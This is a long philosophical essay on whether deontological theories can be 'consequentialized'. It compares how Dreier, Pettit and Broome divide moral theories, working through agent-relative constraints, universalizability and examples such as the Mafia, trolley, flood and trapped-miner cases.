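Consequentialists reply that their opponents have the order of explanation backwards. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* starts from the idea that anyone who acts intentionally is trying to make the world go one way rather than another. Even someone who runs only for the sake of running aims at a world in which he runs. It is then natural to think that people ought to do whatever makes the world go as they ought to want it to go. On this view, what Abe should do depends on what his ends should be. Portmore also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on consequentializing,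 so its replies to critics come from a party to the dispute.

Neither side in this exchange accepts Dreier's claim that only verdicts matter. Portmore compares two theories. The first requires each person to put the end of not murdering before all other ends, while the second forbids murder whatever a person's ends are. He allows that the two could have the same verdicts in every case, but still thinks they are different theories because they explain differently why murder is never permissible.

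William Paley, writing in 1802, held that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God, being perfectly good, wills everyone to maximise happiness. Paley and an ordinary utilitarian agree about every act. But if both came to believe that God is cruel and wants people to torture children for fun, Paley would have to conclude that torturing children is right, and the utilitarian would not.

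Dreier could answer that if a cruel God is possible, the two theories give different verdicts in some possible situation and so are not equivalent. But many theists think that God is necessarily good. If they are right, the two theories agree in every possible situation, even though only one makes morality depend on God. This looks like more than a difference in wording. To deny that, Dreier would need something like the view that ethics has no real structure beyond its verdicts. S. Andrew Schroeder suggests that such a view might support Dreier's argument, but notes that it would be a very strong claim, which Dreier does not argue for.

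### Recipes in every direction

The recipe for consequentializing is an instance of a more general one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. Suppose that on theory X acts are right because they have feature F, while on a rival theory they are right because they have feature G. If we add to X the assumption that an act has F if and only if it has G, X will have the same verdicts as its rival about every act but keep its own explanation. For instance, we can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by starting from the Kantian view that acts are right because they show proper respect for humanity, and adding that an act shows this respect if and only if it maximises happiness. We could likewise turn Kant's ethics into a theory about God's will by assuming that an act accords with God's will if and only if it respects humanity.

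Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, gives a recipe for turning consequentialist theories into deontological ones. Whatever makes an outcome better is treated as a reason for acting, and people ought to do the act that the best reasons support. Egoism then becomes the theory that each person ought to do the best act open to her, and that the best reasons always favour the act that benefits her most. Hurley thinks this also explains much of consequentialism's appeal. Nearly everyone accepts that one may always do what is best, but "best" can describe an act or an outcome, and a deontologist can agree that keeping a promise is the best thing to do.

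The encyclopedia reports a related point that Benjamin Sachs made in 2010. If a consequentialist finds a ranking of outcomes that fits the deontologist's verdicts, the deontologist can accept the same ranking. She can then agree that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to want, but deny that this is what makes their acts right.

One could take all this as support for Dreier, since if every theory can be written in every style, the style a philosopher chooses hardly seems to matter. S. Andrew Schroeder thinks Dreier should welcome Hurley's result. Hurley concludes only that being able to consequentialize a theory is no evidence for consequentialism.

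Hurley's conclusion is safer because these recipes produce matching verdicts by adding an assumption that may be false. Most Kantians deny that respecting people amounts to maximising happiness. A Kantian who came to accept that it does would have changed her mind about respect, which is unlike switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. So whether the deontologist's theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants depends on what kind of assumption consequentializing adds.

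### Consequentialism in more than name

In Abe's case, the added assumption is that the outcome in which he keeps his promise ranks higher relative to him. Mark Schroeder compares such theories to one on which people should maximise what is "orange" relative to them. He distinguishes two ways of understanding "good relative to". It might be a purely theoretical term like "electron", which people understand only through the theory that uses it, or people might already have some grasp of it, as they do of what is good for someone.

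If the term is purely theoretical and we construct Abe's ranking from the deontologist's verdicts, the assumption is true by definition, and Dreier is right that there is only one theory. But that theory is then consequentialist in name only, because the ranking does not make any act right or wrong. Physicists posit electrons to explain what they observe, but a ranking constructed from verdicts cannot explain those verdicts, and Hurley calls it an "explanatory fifth wheel".

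Suppose instead that Abe's ranking records what he ought to prefer, as Smith and Portmore believe. The theory is then consequentialist in substance, but the assumption is a claim about preferences that a deontologist can reject. What we ought to do sometimes seems to differ from what we ought to prefer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a theory implies that I ought to turn my daughter in to the police, though it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I do not. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by what I ought to prefer must give up one of these judgements. Portmore accepts that he may have to reject some of the deontologist's verdicts, since he wants the most coherent set of beliefs overall rather than a perfect match with those verdicts.

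So a match in verdicts is guaranteed only when the ranking has no content of its own. If it does have content, the two theories might still agree about every act, but a deontologist and a consequentialist would disagree about whether Abe's duty depends on what he ought to prefer. The old division between deontology and consequentialism is still meaningful if it marks that disagreement.

### Three arguments for consequentializing

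S. Andrew Schroeder points out that philosophers who consequentialize theories have different and partly incompatible purposes. Portmore and others give what he calls the *intuitive* argument. They want to keep the attractive idea that one may always bring about the best outcome, while avoiding utilitarianism's unattractive verdicts. Dreier gives the *assimilation* argument, that the deontologist's theory is already a form of consequentialism. Others give a *pragmatic* argument, that rankings are useful tools whether or not consequentialism is true. Seth Lazar, for instance, uses rankings to apply decision theory to deontological ethics and so work out what people ought to do when they are unsure of the facts.

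The intuitive argument and the assimilation argument cannot both succeed, because a theory cannot be more plausible than a notational variant of itself. If "good" just means "worth choosing", as Dreier suspects, then the claim that people may always do what is best is a tautology, so it cannot be what attracts anyone to consequentialism.

Daniel Muñoz, in "The Rejection of Consequentializing" (2021), argues that consequentializers themselves undercut the intuitive argument for consequentialism. He thinks consequentialism is compelling because of an outcome-based view of action, which leaves no room for the distinction between killing and letting die. Someone who ranks killing one person as worse than letting five die relies on that distinction, and so gives up what made consequentialism compelling. This is a problem for Portmore but not for Dreier, who does not need consequentialism to be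 more attractive than its rivals.

Against Dreier, S. Andrew Schroeder argues that many deontologists can define goodness without appealing to what is worth choosing. He borrows a deliberately simple theory from Nozick, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one creature can make up for a loss to another, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and rests on the separateness of persons. These differences give someone who holds the theory a good reason to use "goodness" for happiness alone, and to say that goodness is only one of the things that make an act worth choosing.

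Combining the two into a single ranking loses information. If a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, many deontologists would say that the act is wrong but has a better outcome than the permissible alternatives. A single ranking has to place it below every permissible act, at best alongside acts such as giving slightly too little to charity. The verdict is still correct, but the ranking no longer shows that the act did more good than the alternatives, which might matter to how the parents should respond or whether anyone should punish the doctor.

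An example from Frank Jackson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also uses against Dreier, separates rankings from verdicts in another way. In it, wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, dreadful things if I raise only my left, and acceptable things if I raise only my right or neither. I can raise both, but if I raise my left I will not in fact raise my right. Some philosophers think I ought not to raise my left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others think I ought to, because it is part of the best thing I could do. They agree about how good each outcome is but disagree about what I ought to do, so "has the top-ranked outcome" does not seem to mean the same as "ought to be done".

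The pragmatic argument shows why explanations matter in practice, though it does not threaten the old division. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act that has an even chance of fulfilling an obligation or of being morally neutral. S. Andrew Schroeder answers that some Kantians would reject the question, because for them an act's status depends on the principle the agent is acting on, and there is no uncertainty about whether that principle fulfils the obligation. The consequentialized version of their theory, however, is designed to answer such questions. Two people who have agreed about every case so far may therefore disagree about a new kind of case, because they reached the same verdicts for different reasons.

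### The victim's claim and the agent's clean hands

If an agent's ranking is about what the agent ought to prefer, consequentialists must show that people ought to have the preferences that constraints require. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, doubts that they can. He assumes that the better an outcome is, the more it deserves to be favoured, where favouring covers any positive attitude. If that also holds for goodness relative to an agent, I should oppose my murdering John more strongly than George's murdering him, which Emet finds self-centred.

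He supports the charge by comparing wrongs with good deeds. Suppose either Jane or I could help a stranger, and Jane's help would do him slightly more good. If I still wanted to be the one who helped, I would be looking for glory. My good deeds don't deserve extra favour just because they are mine, so it is hard to see why my wrongs should deserve extra disfavour, let alone enough to outweigh five or fifty murders by other people.

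Emet suggests that constraints come from the victim instead. The person I would have to kill has a claim against my killing her. This claim concerns what I do to her, and she generally has no claim over what I favour. So I might rightly favour the outcome in which fewer people die and still be forbidden to bring it about.

Christopher Howard made a similar objection in "Consequentialists Must Kill" (2021), using a version of Mafia in which killing one stranger would save five others. According to Portmore, who quotes him, Howard thinks a consequentialist can explain why the killing is wrong only by appealing to a self-centred preference for keeping one's hands clean. Howard thinks the true explanation is the value of the person one would kill.

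Portmore replies that an explanation can start with the victim and still include the agent's preferences. His own theory, *Kantsequentialism*, holds that persons are ends in themselves to whom everyone owes respect. Because I owe my potential victim respect, I ought to prefer the outcome in which I do not treat her as a mere means, and because I ought to prefer that outcome, it would be wrong to kill her. Portmore accuses Howard of a fallacy, since a reason that ultimately comes from the victim may also come from my preferences.

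This answers Howard's charge that consequentialists must start from the agent, but it does not fully answer Emet, who denies that I ought to have the preference. Portmore treats respect as primarily an attitude, which shapes what I ought to prefer and thereby what I ought to do. Emet thinks the victim's claim applies directly to my act. If he is right, Portmore's step through preference is unnecessary, because the claim forbids the killing whatever I ought to prefer.

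The middle step seems more useful when several ends compete. Portmore thinks it permissible to break a promise to help a friend move if doing so would save someone from losing a limb, or would prevent a thousand other people from breaking similar promises. A list of ends with different weights yields these verdicts easily, while a strict side-constraint would need a long list of exceptions. But a theory can weigh considerations without being consequentialist, and Portmore counts followers of Ross as non-consequentialists who do this.

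In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, an essay on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Portmore also argues that his theory, Kantsequentialism, is both deontological and act-consequentialist. He separates the feature that makes an act right from the fact that ultimately explains why it is right. Paley traced rightness back to God's perfect goodness, but he held that God's willing an act makes it right, so philosophers classify his theory as one about God's will. In the same way, Portmore counts Kantsequentialism as act-consequentialist because, on this theory, the ranking of outcomes makes acts right, and as deontological because its constraints ultimately rest on respect. A commenter replied that the theory merely mimics deontology. For Ross, the reason to keep a promise is that one made it, regardless of how the outcomes rank.

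### Hammerton's trilemma

Hammerton argues that some deontologists may turn out to be agent-relative consequentialists without realising it, because they rarely say exactly what their constraints require. His example is Sylvia, who has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César. She can keep her promises to Asha and Beth, or her promise to César, but not all three. In one version all the promises fall due now. In the other, César's is due now and the other two next week. The table compares four rules, all of which forbid Sylvia to break a promise to stop other people from breaking theirs:

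| Rule | All due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break promises | Wrong whatever she does | Wrong whatever she does |
| Do not break promises if you are able to keep them all | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking | Break César's | Break César's |
| At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment | Break César's | Keep César's |

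When all the promises are due now, it seems clear that Sylvia should disappoint one person rather than two. A more violent example makes this harder to deny. Carlo, an anarchist, is throwing a grenade into a crowd when he realises that this is wrong. It is too late to stop, but he can decide, by flicking his wrist, whether the grenade kills one person or two, and surely he should choose one.

Neither of the first two deontological rules helps Sylvia choose. The other two do, but each requires her to minimise something, which looks like agent-relative consequentialism. The deontologist's remaining option is an anti-aggregation principle, roughly the view that wronging two people is no worse than wronging one, but Hammerton thinks this conflicts with common sense. He concludes that agent-relative consequentialists can accommodate common-sense morality better than deontologists can.

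The trilemma is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that deontologists never minimise or maximise anything. It is less serious if the two camps differ in how they explain their verdicts. A deontologist can tell Sylvia to break only her promise to César because Asha and Beth each have a claim on her, and she would wrong more people by failing both. Hammerton has a further argument that could remove this difference. He holds that ordinary moral thought connects rules about maximising states of affairs with moral value, so anyone who accepts such rules in an agent-relative form is committed to agent-relative value. But even if breaking one promise is better relative to Sylvia than breaking two, it may be better *because* she wrongs fewer people, as Carritt and Ross would presumably say.

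### Two divisions

If explanations matter as well as verdicts, theories divide in two ways. They can give everyone the same ranking or give different people different ones, and they can make acts right because of how their outcomes rank or for some other reason:

| What makes an act right | Same ranking for everyone | Different rankings for different people |
|---|---|---|
| How its outcome ranks | Classical utilitarianism | Egoism, Kantsequentialism |
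| Something else | Paley's theory | Ross's theory, Kant's theory |

This does not restore the old division. Philosophers who contrasted consequentialism with deontology were usually comparing utilitarianism with theories like Ross's, which are in opposite corners of the table and so differ in both ways. Dreier was right that we need to separate the two differences, and that agent-relativity explains why these theories disagree about Mafia. But he was wrong in 2011 to think that theories that agree about every act cannot differ in any other way.

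One advantage of his division is that we can apply it knowing only the theories' verdicts, since it puts theories that agree about every possible act on the same side. The explanatory division requires us to know why each person thinks the acts are right, and an explanation can have several steps. Portmore starts from respect for persons and reaches verdicts through a ranking of outcomes. Rule-consequentialists start from good outcomes and reach verdicts through a code of rules. To classify either theory, we have to decide which step counts. Portmore chooses the feature that makes the act right, so his own theory counts as act-consequentialist and rule-consequentialism does not.

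## Where Pettit and Broome draw the line

Philip Pettit and John Broome both divided moral theories in 1991, two years before Dreier's article, but each drew the line in a different place. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome sorted theories into teleological and non-teleological ones. Pettit had read the whole book in draft. In a chapter for Peter Singer's *A Companion to Ethics*, Pettit described consequentialists as people who promote values and their opponents as people who honour them. He took up Dreier's 1993 proposal in a 2024 handbook chapter.

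### Promoting and honouring

You can care about a value and either promote it or honour it. Suppose the value is that people do not kill one another. If you promote it in Mafia, you kill the third stranger, because there will then be one killing instead of two. If you honour it, you refuse to kill, even though more people will be killed.

In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit (2000) speaks of "instantiating" a pattern rather than honouring a value, and illustrates the contrast with two kinds of pacifist. One refuses to use violence himself. The other wants as little violence as possible and would fight a war to end all wars. The two often agree in practice. Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

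Pettit thinks the same contrast separates consequentialists from all their opponents. Kantians, virtue ethicists, rights theorists and contractualists describe different patterns, such as treating people as ends or respecting their rights, but they all tell each agent to follow the pattern even when doing so will result in less of it overall. A consequentialist can value any of these patterns, so we can't tell which side someone is on just from what they value.

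Pettit came to doubt, however, that people can instantiate every value a consequentialist might want to promote, and he cites McNaughton and Rawling's "Honoring and Promoting Values" (1992). One of his own examples of a value is the saving of uninhabited wildernesses. It is hard to see how a person who protects a wilderness could also instantiate one.

Even when both responses are possible, honouring a value can change the agent's aim. In an example from *Deontology*, you can produce either ten units of good or five. If you produce ten, I will produce none. If you produce five, I will produce six. A consequentialist tells you to produce five, because our total is then eleven rather than ten. Someone who wanted to exemplify the production of good in his own acts would presumably produce ten. His aim is agent-relative because it concerns what he himself produces, although he started from the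 same value as the consequentialist.

### Why Pettit reserves the word for neutral theories

Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, turns this into a general argument. He identifies two elements in consequentialism. *Neutralism* is the view that the goods that determine what is right are not tied to a particular agent, time or place. It excludes "my welfare", "overall welfare now" and "overall welfare here". *Promotionalism* is the view that an act is right because it promotes the good better than the alternatives do.

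Pettit considers neutralism more basic than promotionalism, because he thinks neutralism entails it. Suppose someone says that respect is a neutral good but that each person ought to honour it rather than promote it. Pettit argues that this view in effect requires each person to promote an agent-relative good, his own respectful treatment of others, and so is no longer neutral. Louise had made a similar argument in 2004.

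Pettit gives two reasons for declining the wide usage of "consequentialism" that Dreier, Smith and Portmore favour. First, consequentialism developed in the twentieth century as a generalisation of the utilitarianism of Bentham and Mill, who were concerned with everyone's happiness. Second, the narrower usage contrasts more sharply with the alternatives. Pettit classes as non-consequentialist any theory on which the right does not depend on the good at all or depends partly on a non-neutral good, and any theory that tells people to promote a neutral good subject to an agent-relative constraint. Hurley, reviewing Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, places him in a "shrinking group" of consequentialists who still evaluate outcomes impersonally.

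Neutralism entails promotionalism only if neutralism concerns the aims a theory gives people, not just what the theory counts as good. S. Andrew Schroeder borrows from Nozick a theory that tells people to maximise happiness but never to sacrifice one human being for others. This theory has a neutral account of the good, but it does not tell people to promote the good without limit.

If neutralism does concern aims, Pettit draws the line almost exactly where Dreier does. One difference concerns time. Broome's rule about rescuing the miners who are trapped now gives everyone the same aim at any moment, but Pettit would not count it as neutral. Another difference concerns satisficing. A utilitarian who asks only for 80% of the best available total gives everyone the same aim but does not tell them to promote happiness as far as possible. Pettit replies that it is irrational to settle for less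 of a goal when getting more is just as easy, except as an indirect way of maximising. This may be why he claims only that every *plausible* neutral theory is promotional.

### The argument from universalizability

Pettit also has an argument that the theories on the other side of his line share a problem. He developed it in 2000, building on the account of consequentialism in his contribution to *Three Methods of Ethics* (1997), "The Consequentialist Perspective". The problem concerns universalizability, the requirement that people in the same circumstances ought to do the same thing. Applied to Franz's choice between murdering and letting Hans and Jens murder, the argument runs as follows:

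1. Franz ought not to murder, even to stop Hans and Jens.
2. Whatever makes this true of Franz makes it true of everyone, so Hans and Jens ought not to murder either.
3. Anyone who judges an act right has a reason to prefer that the agent do it.
4. So Franz has a reason to prefer that he refrain from murder, and reasons of the same kind to prefer that Hans and Jens refrain.
5. Franz cannot satisfy all of these preferences. If he refrains, two men will murder. If he murders, only he will.
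6. He may not give his own conduct extra weight because it is his, since that would go against the spirit of universalizability.
7. So he ought to murder, which contradicts the first premise.

To support the third premise, Pettit imagines someone who calls an act the right choice and then adds that he sees no good reason to prefer that it happen. We would wonder whether the speaker knew what he was saying. Pettit sets aside the ordinary objections to interfering in other people's lives by stipulating that no other values are at stake. He also does not read universalizability as a demand for collective action. If one person ought to swim out to a drowning child, then anyone else in the same position ought to as well, but it does not follow that everyone on the beach should swim out at once.

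Consequentialists avoid the contradiction because they reject the first premise. Someone who accepts the conclusion becomes what Pettit calls a reflexive consequentialist, whose goal is to have as many people as possible follow the pattern. He suspects that many people who think they reject consequentialism are reflexive consequentialists. One of his examples is a believer in just deserts who wants courts to pass an occasional exemplary sentence so that fewer offenders go unpunished overall.

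Others can escape, Pettit thinks, by making "right" work like "prudent". What is prudent for Franz may not be prudent for Hans, and it gives Hans no reason to want Franz to do it. Write "right<sub>F</sub>" for "right by Franz's standards" and "right<sub>X</sub>" for "right by *X*'s standards". There are then two ways to universalize Franz's judgement:

- For every agent *X*, it is right<sub>F</sub> that *X* refrain from murder.
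- For every agent *X*, it is right<sub>X</sub> that *X* refrain from murder.

If Franz accepts the first statement, he has a reason to want everyone to refrain, and the contradiction returns. The second gives him a reason to want himself to refrain, but not to want others to, so he can refuse to murder.

This escape, however, means that Franz and Hans no longer attribute the same property to an act when they call it right. Franz can justify himself to Hans only by showing that Hans would have had a matching justification in Franz's place. Pettit compares them to patriots of different countries, who understand each other's devotion without sharing its object. Truth does not become relative, since Hans can agree that refusing is right relative to Franz. Pettit calls the drawback substantial but does not say that it rules out this escape.

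Pettit also examines two attempts to avoid this problem. In a 1996 paper about moral language, Dreier suggested that to approve of promise-keeping is to want to be a promise-keeper oneself. Franz can then judge that Hans ought to keep his promises without having any reason to want Hans to keep them. In three papers from the 1990s, including "Honoring and Promoting Values", McNaughton and Rawling get the same result from their standard form for rules. They read the rule against murder so that Franz can accept it without having the same reason to want Hans to comply as he has for complying himself. Pettit replies that both proposals are relativistic in their own way, because they allow a judgement of rightness to give a person reasons only about his own acts.

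### Which theories have the problem

The argument applies even if the rule is not a constraint. Suppose Franz is an egoist who thinks that he ought to pursue his own interests and that Hans and Jens ought to pursue theirs. By the same steps, if he could get the other two to look after themselves only by neglecting himself, he ought to neglect himself, which no egoist would accept. Pettit's own examples include parents, who might do most to get children looked after by campaigning for it while neglecting their own children. Franz is in the same position even if he maximises, always bringing about the outcome that ranks highest for him, because his ranking differs from Hans's.

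As Dreier would have predicted, the argument therefore applies to agent-relative theories in general, whether they require people to honour a value, promote their own good or obey a rule.

It probably does not refute any of them. Gleeson (2005), in *Pettit on consequentialism and universalizability*, objects that Pettit relies on a question-begging reading of the impartiality that universalization involves. The objection seems right. Universalizability requires Franz to judge Hans by the standard he applies to himself. The claim that Franz must also care about Hans's compliance as much as his own goes further, and comes close to assuming that everyone should have the same aim.

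We can also question the link between rightness and preference. Jens can agree that Franz is right to refuse, in the same sense of "right", and still rank the result lower himself. Pettit would call this another form of relativism, but it is much less damaging than the version in which "right" changes meaning from speaker to speaker. Franz and Jens lack only a common aim, which agent-relativity does not require.

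Utilitarians cannot accept an unrestricted version of the link either. Suppose Ana can rescue ten people from a fire. If she does, two onlookers will wrongly ignore two drowning swimmers, though each could easily save one. If she stands idle, her example will shame the onlookers into acting. Rescuing the ten therefore leads to one right act and two wrong ones, while standing idle leads to two right acts and one wrong one. A utilitarian still tells her to rescue the ten, because utilitarians prefer right acts only for the lives they save.

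The argument works against a deontologist only if her reasons for preferring right acts come from the pattern of conduct itself and are equally strong whoever follows it. She could deny this by saying, for example, that Franz's reason not to murder comes from his victim's claim on him, and that this claim gives him no reason to reduce the total number of murders.

### Duties that do not start from a value

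In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling (1998) think that deontologists lose the argument once they present a constraint as a response to a value consequentialists have overlooked. A deontologist might complain, for example, that killing one person to save two fails to respect persons. The consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad, then ask why you should not treat one person disrespectfully to prevent two others from being treated that way. McNaughton and Rawling call this reply the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner", because it can suck up any value the deontologist proposes.

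They conclude that deontologists need a different structure, and they find it in Ross. He thought consequentialists recognise only one morally important relation between a person and his neighbours, which is that he might benefit them. But a neighbour may also be his creditor, child or friend, or someone he has made a promise to, and Ross held that each of these relations is the basis of a duty. A man who has promised to help his neighbour owes her that help, even if breaking the promise would lead to more promise-keeping overall.

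Constraints are harder to explain in this way, because it is wrong to torture even a stranger with whom one has no special relationship. McNaughton and Rawling offer two suggestions. One is that torturing someone would put you in a relation to them that you should avoid almost whatever the consequences, and that is morally different from the relation you would have to them if you allowed someone else to torture them. The other is that everyone is already related, through common humanity or as children of God, and that torture violates this relation. They do not claim that this proves deontology true, but they point out that consequentialists also leave a basic assumption unexplained, that morality should be concerned only with increasing value.

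The vacuum cleaner works only on values that everyone has the same reason to promote. If disrespect by Franz is especially bad relative to Franz, he can still refuse to treat one person disrespectfully, even when doing it would prevent two similar acts by others. So one can resist the consequentialist by saying either that some duties do not come from value at all or that value differs from person to person. McNaughton and Rawling choose the first option and hold that these duties are also agent-relative. Broome treats whether a duty comes from value and whether it is agent-relative as separate issues.

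### Broome's teleological theories

In Broome's usage, a theory is teleological if the goodness of the alternatives determines what a person ought to do. The definition does not require goodness to be the same for everyone, so egoism is teleological as well as agent-relative. Pettit notes that Broome's "teleological" covers the theories that Dreier and others call consequentialist in the wide sense.

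Side constraints, by contrast, are non-teleological. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome explains this by saying that a side constraint determines directly what a person ought or ought not to do, not by making some alternative better or worse. The usual explanation is that side constraints give different people different aims. Broome thinks philosophers associate non-teleological ethics with agent-relativity partly because they assume that every side constraint is agent-relative. He rejects that assumption, while Hammerton defends it.

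Two people who think that Franz must refuse to murder can therefore disagree about whether the constraint is teleological. One may think he must refuse because his murdering is worse, relative to him, than Hans and Jens both murdering. The other may think he must follow the rule "do not murder" regardless of what is better or worse relative to anyone. Pettit mentions both kinds of theory, those that rely on a non-neutral good and those that add an agent-relative constraint to a neutral good, and calls them equivalent. Broome counts only the first kind as teleological.

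### What an ordering adds

If goodness determines what people ought to do, their duties have the same structure as "better than", which is transitive. So someone who ought to choose A over B and B over C also ought to choose A over C. Duties that come from direct prohibitions need not follow this pattern.

A trolley case shows how they can fail to. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can stop it by pushing Tom in front of it, which will break his leg. Suppose a theory forbids this, because you would be using Tom as a means, and requires you to let the trolley run. Now suppose you could also turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill Tom, and the theory permits this because his death would be a side effect. Pushing him may then seem permissible after all, because he would much rather have a broken leg than die. Frances Kamm has defended exceptions of this kind.

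| Options | Let the trolley run | Turn it onto Tom | Push Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the side track | required | not available | forbidden |
| With the side track | permitted | permitted | permitted |

No ordering of the three outcomes yields these verdicts, unless pushing Tom counts as a different outcome when turning the trolley is possible. If pushing Tom is wrong when there is no side track, then letting the trolley run must be better than pushing him. You can also let it run when there is a side track, so pushing him still cannot be the best option.

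Verdicts like these show that no single ordering by goodness determines what you ought to do. But even if a theory's verdicts match such an ordering, goodness may not explain them.

Economists have studied orderings closely because they use them to describe people's preferences. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) argues that philosophers can use the same methods to analyse the "structure of good", meaning how goods that come to different people, or at different times, combine to make a life or a society good overall. According to the abstract in Broome's *Publications to 5 July 2023*, his earlier article "Deontology and economics" (1992) argues that the methods of economic analysis are needed even to define deontological morality. This makes sense if a deontologist is someone whose duties lack the structure that goodness would give them.

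### When people ought to do the worse thing

A story in *Ethics out of Economics* shows that a theory can depart from teleology without giving people different aims. A river will soon flood one side of a valley, ruining the farmers there and making those on the other side rich, since they will have less competition. The government could prevent the flood, but it would have to tax everyone to do so. Each side has the same number of farmers, and each farmer thinks the river will probably spare his side.

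Suppose that there are 100 farmers on each side, that modest prosperity is worth 10 units of wellbeing to a farmer, ruin 0 and riches 16, and that each farmer thinks he has a three-in-four chance of escaping the flood:

| | Prevent the flood | Let it come |
|---|---|---|
| What each farmer expects | 10 | ¾ × 16 + ¼ × 0 = 12 |
| What the valley gets in total | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 100 × 16 + 100 × 0 = 1,600 |

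Every farmer prefers to let the flood come, though preventing it is better. The farmers may be rational, because a flood like this happens only once and there is no objectively correct probability for them to get wrong. Broome is inclined to think that the government should respect their unanimous choice and so ought to do the worse thing.

This reasoning doesn't require different people to have different aims. The government, the farmers and a visitor could all want the farmers' choice to take effect. A consequentialist could reply that overriding everyone's wishes is itself bad, so letting the flood come is better. If so, the case becomes teleological but remains agent-neutral. Broome avoids this by stipulating that preventing the flood is better. He treats the farmers' choice as affecting what the government ought to do without making the outcome better.

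Broome's ethics includes other exceptions of this kind. In *A Clean Sweep*, Korte and Mullins (2025) interviewed him about his work, including his preference for the word "teleological" over "consequentialism". He holds that promoting goodness is a central moral aim but not the whole of morality, because fairness and justice have structures of their own. For example, he thinks governments should limit climate change because of the good it would do, but that individuals have a duty of *justice* to offset their own carbon emissions.

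Broome's own ethics therefore includes duties of both kinds, and each kind can be neutral or relative:

| | Everyone has the same aim | Different people have different aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Teleological** | Classical utilitarianism | Egoism; a constraint based on what is worse relative to each agent |
| **Non-teleological** | Respecting the farmers' choice when it is worse | Ross's duty to keep one's promises; a constraint that directly forbids each agent to murder |

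### Three schemes compared

Dreier, Pettit and Broome would classify three standard examples as follows. The ban on lying tells each person not to lie, even to prevent more lies by others:

| Theory or rule | Dreier | Pettit | Broome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Agent-neutral | Consequentialist | Teleological |
| Egoism | Agent-relative | Non-consequentialist | Teleological |
| Ban on lying | Agent-relative | Non-consequentialist | Non-teleological, if it works as a side constraint |

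Dreier and Pettit group all three in the same way. They disagree about what to call the groups and about whether agent-relative theories have a special problem. If the argument from universalizability fails, their disagreement is mostly about the labels.

Broome's division differs from theirs over egoism, which he groups with utilitarianism. Egoists and utilitarians both hold that people should do whatever is best, and they disagree only about whose good counts. Someone who accepts a ban on lying, however, may say that lying is wrong regardless of what is best.

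Broome's scheme also distinguishes the sides of a dispute that Dreier's and Pettit's do not. Portmore, for instance, prefers an agent-relative form of act-consequentialism to a theory of side constraints. Dreier classes both theories as agent-relative, and Pettit classes both as non-consequentialist. Broome classes only the first as teleological.

Broome's division is harder to apply, however, because it depends on why lying is wrong, and two people who never lie may give different reasons.

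## Whether a constraint can be agent-neutral

Broome thinks some side constraints are agent-neutral. If he is right, a theory can forbid you to kill in Mafia, where killing one stranger would prevent two killings, and still belong on the same side of Dreier's division as utilitarianism. Dreier's division would then no longer explain why utilitarians and deontologists disagree about such cases.

### The trapped miner

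In *Weighing Goods*, Broome gives the example of a rule that everything available must be spent on rescuing a miner who is trapped now, even though this leaves less for safety measures and more miners will die later. He calls the rule a side constraint because it holds despite those later deaths, and agent-neutral because it requires all of us equally to help the trapped miner. He accepts that it is time-relative.

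Hammerton argues that the rule seems agent-neutral only because we imagine everyone cooperating. Suppose you own a dump truck that would help to clear the rubble. Two rivals have already offered theirs, but out of jealousy they will withdraw them if you offer yours. If the rule is that each person must contribute everything she has, you must send your truck, though the miner will then get one truck instead of two. This rule is a constraint, but it is agent-relative, because each person's aim concerns her own contribution. If the rule is that everyone must get the miner as much help as possible, you should keep your truck back. Everyone then has the same aim, but Hammerton says that this version contains no constraint, because it never forbids an act that would prevent several others of the same type.

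That is true of a single day, but Broome's rule also applies across days. Suppose that if you get every available truck to the mine today, two other people will keep trucks away from trapped miners next month. You could prevent this by keeping the trucks away today. The agent-neutral version of the rule still forbids that, because everyone's aim today is to help the miner who is trapped today. The rule is therefore a constraint, even though everyone has the same aim on any given day. It forbids denying help to a miner who is currently trapped, even when one such act would prevent two others.

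A rule about killing could work in the same way. If everyone's aim at each moment is to minimize the number of people killed at that moment, you must refuse in Mafia, provided the gangsters would kill later than you would. The rule is odd, since it gives nobody a reason to prevent tomorrow's killings. But it suggests that a constraint has to be relative either to agents or to times, a possibility Hammerton mentions in discussing Broome. Dreier divides theories only by whether they are relative to agents.

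### Ensuring that no one kills

Dougherty starts from a bystander who is watching you decide what to do in Mafia. A deontologist can say that the bystander should want you to refuse, and should stop you from killing if she can, even though she knows that two people will die as a result. To explain why you and she should both oppose the killing, Dougherty proposes that each agent should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. In McNaughton and Rawling's standard form, the rule looks like this:

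(*x*)(*x* must ensure that [for every *y*, *y* does not kill to prevent more killings by others])

The brackets contain no *x*, so the rule passes their test for agent-neutrality. Dougherty points out that any agent-relative constraint has a counterpart of this kind, with "no one" in place of "she herself". He thinks such rules should appeal to deontologists because they would unite everyone in opposing the same acts.

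In his 2017 reply, *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, Hammerton objects that "ensure" is ambiguous. Call a killing that prevents more killings by others a preventive killing. "Ensure" could mean three things:

- *Guarantee.* Everyone must make certain that no preventive killing ever happens, which is impossible.
- *Promote.* Everyone must keep preventive killings to a minimum. Suppose that Tom and Mary are each about to commit one, and that they would be so horrified to see you commit one that they would both give up. You must then kill, so the rule is not a constraint.
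- *Honour.* Each person must respect, in her own acts, the value of there being no preventive killings. You must not kill to stop Tom and Mary, but your aim now concerns your own conduct, so the rule is agent-relative.

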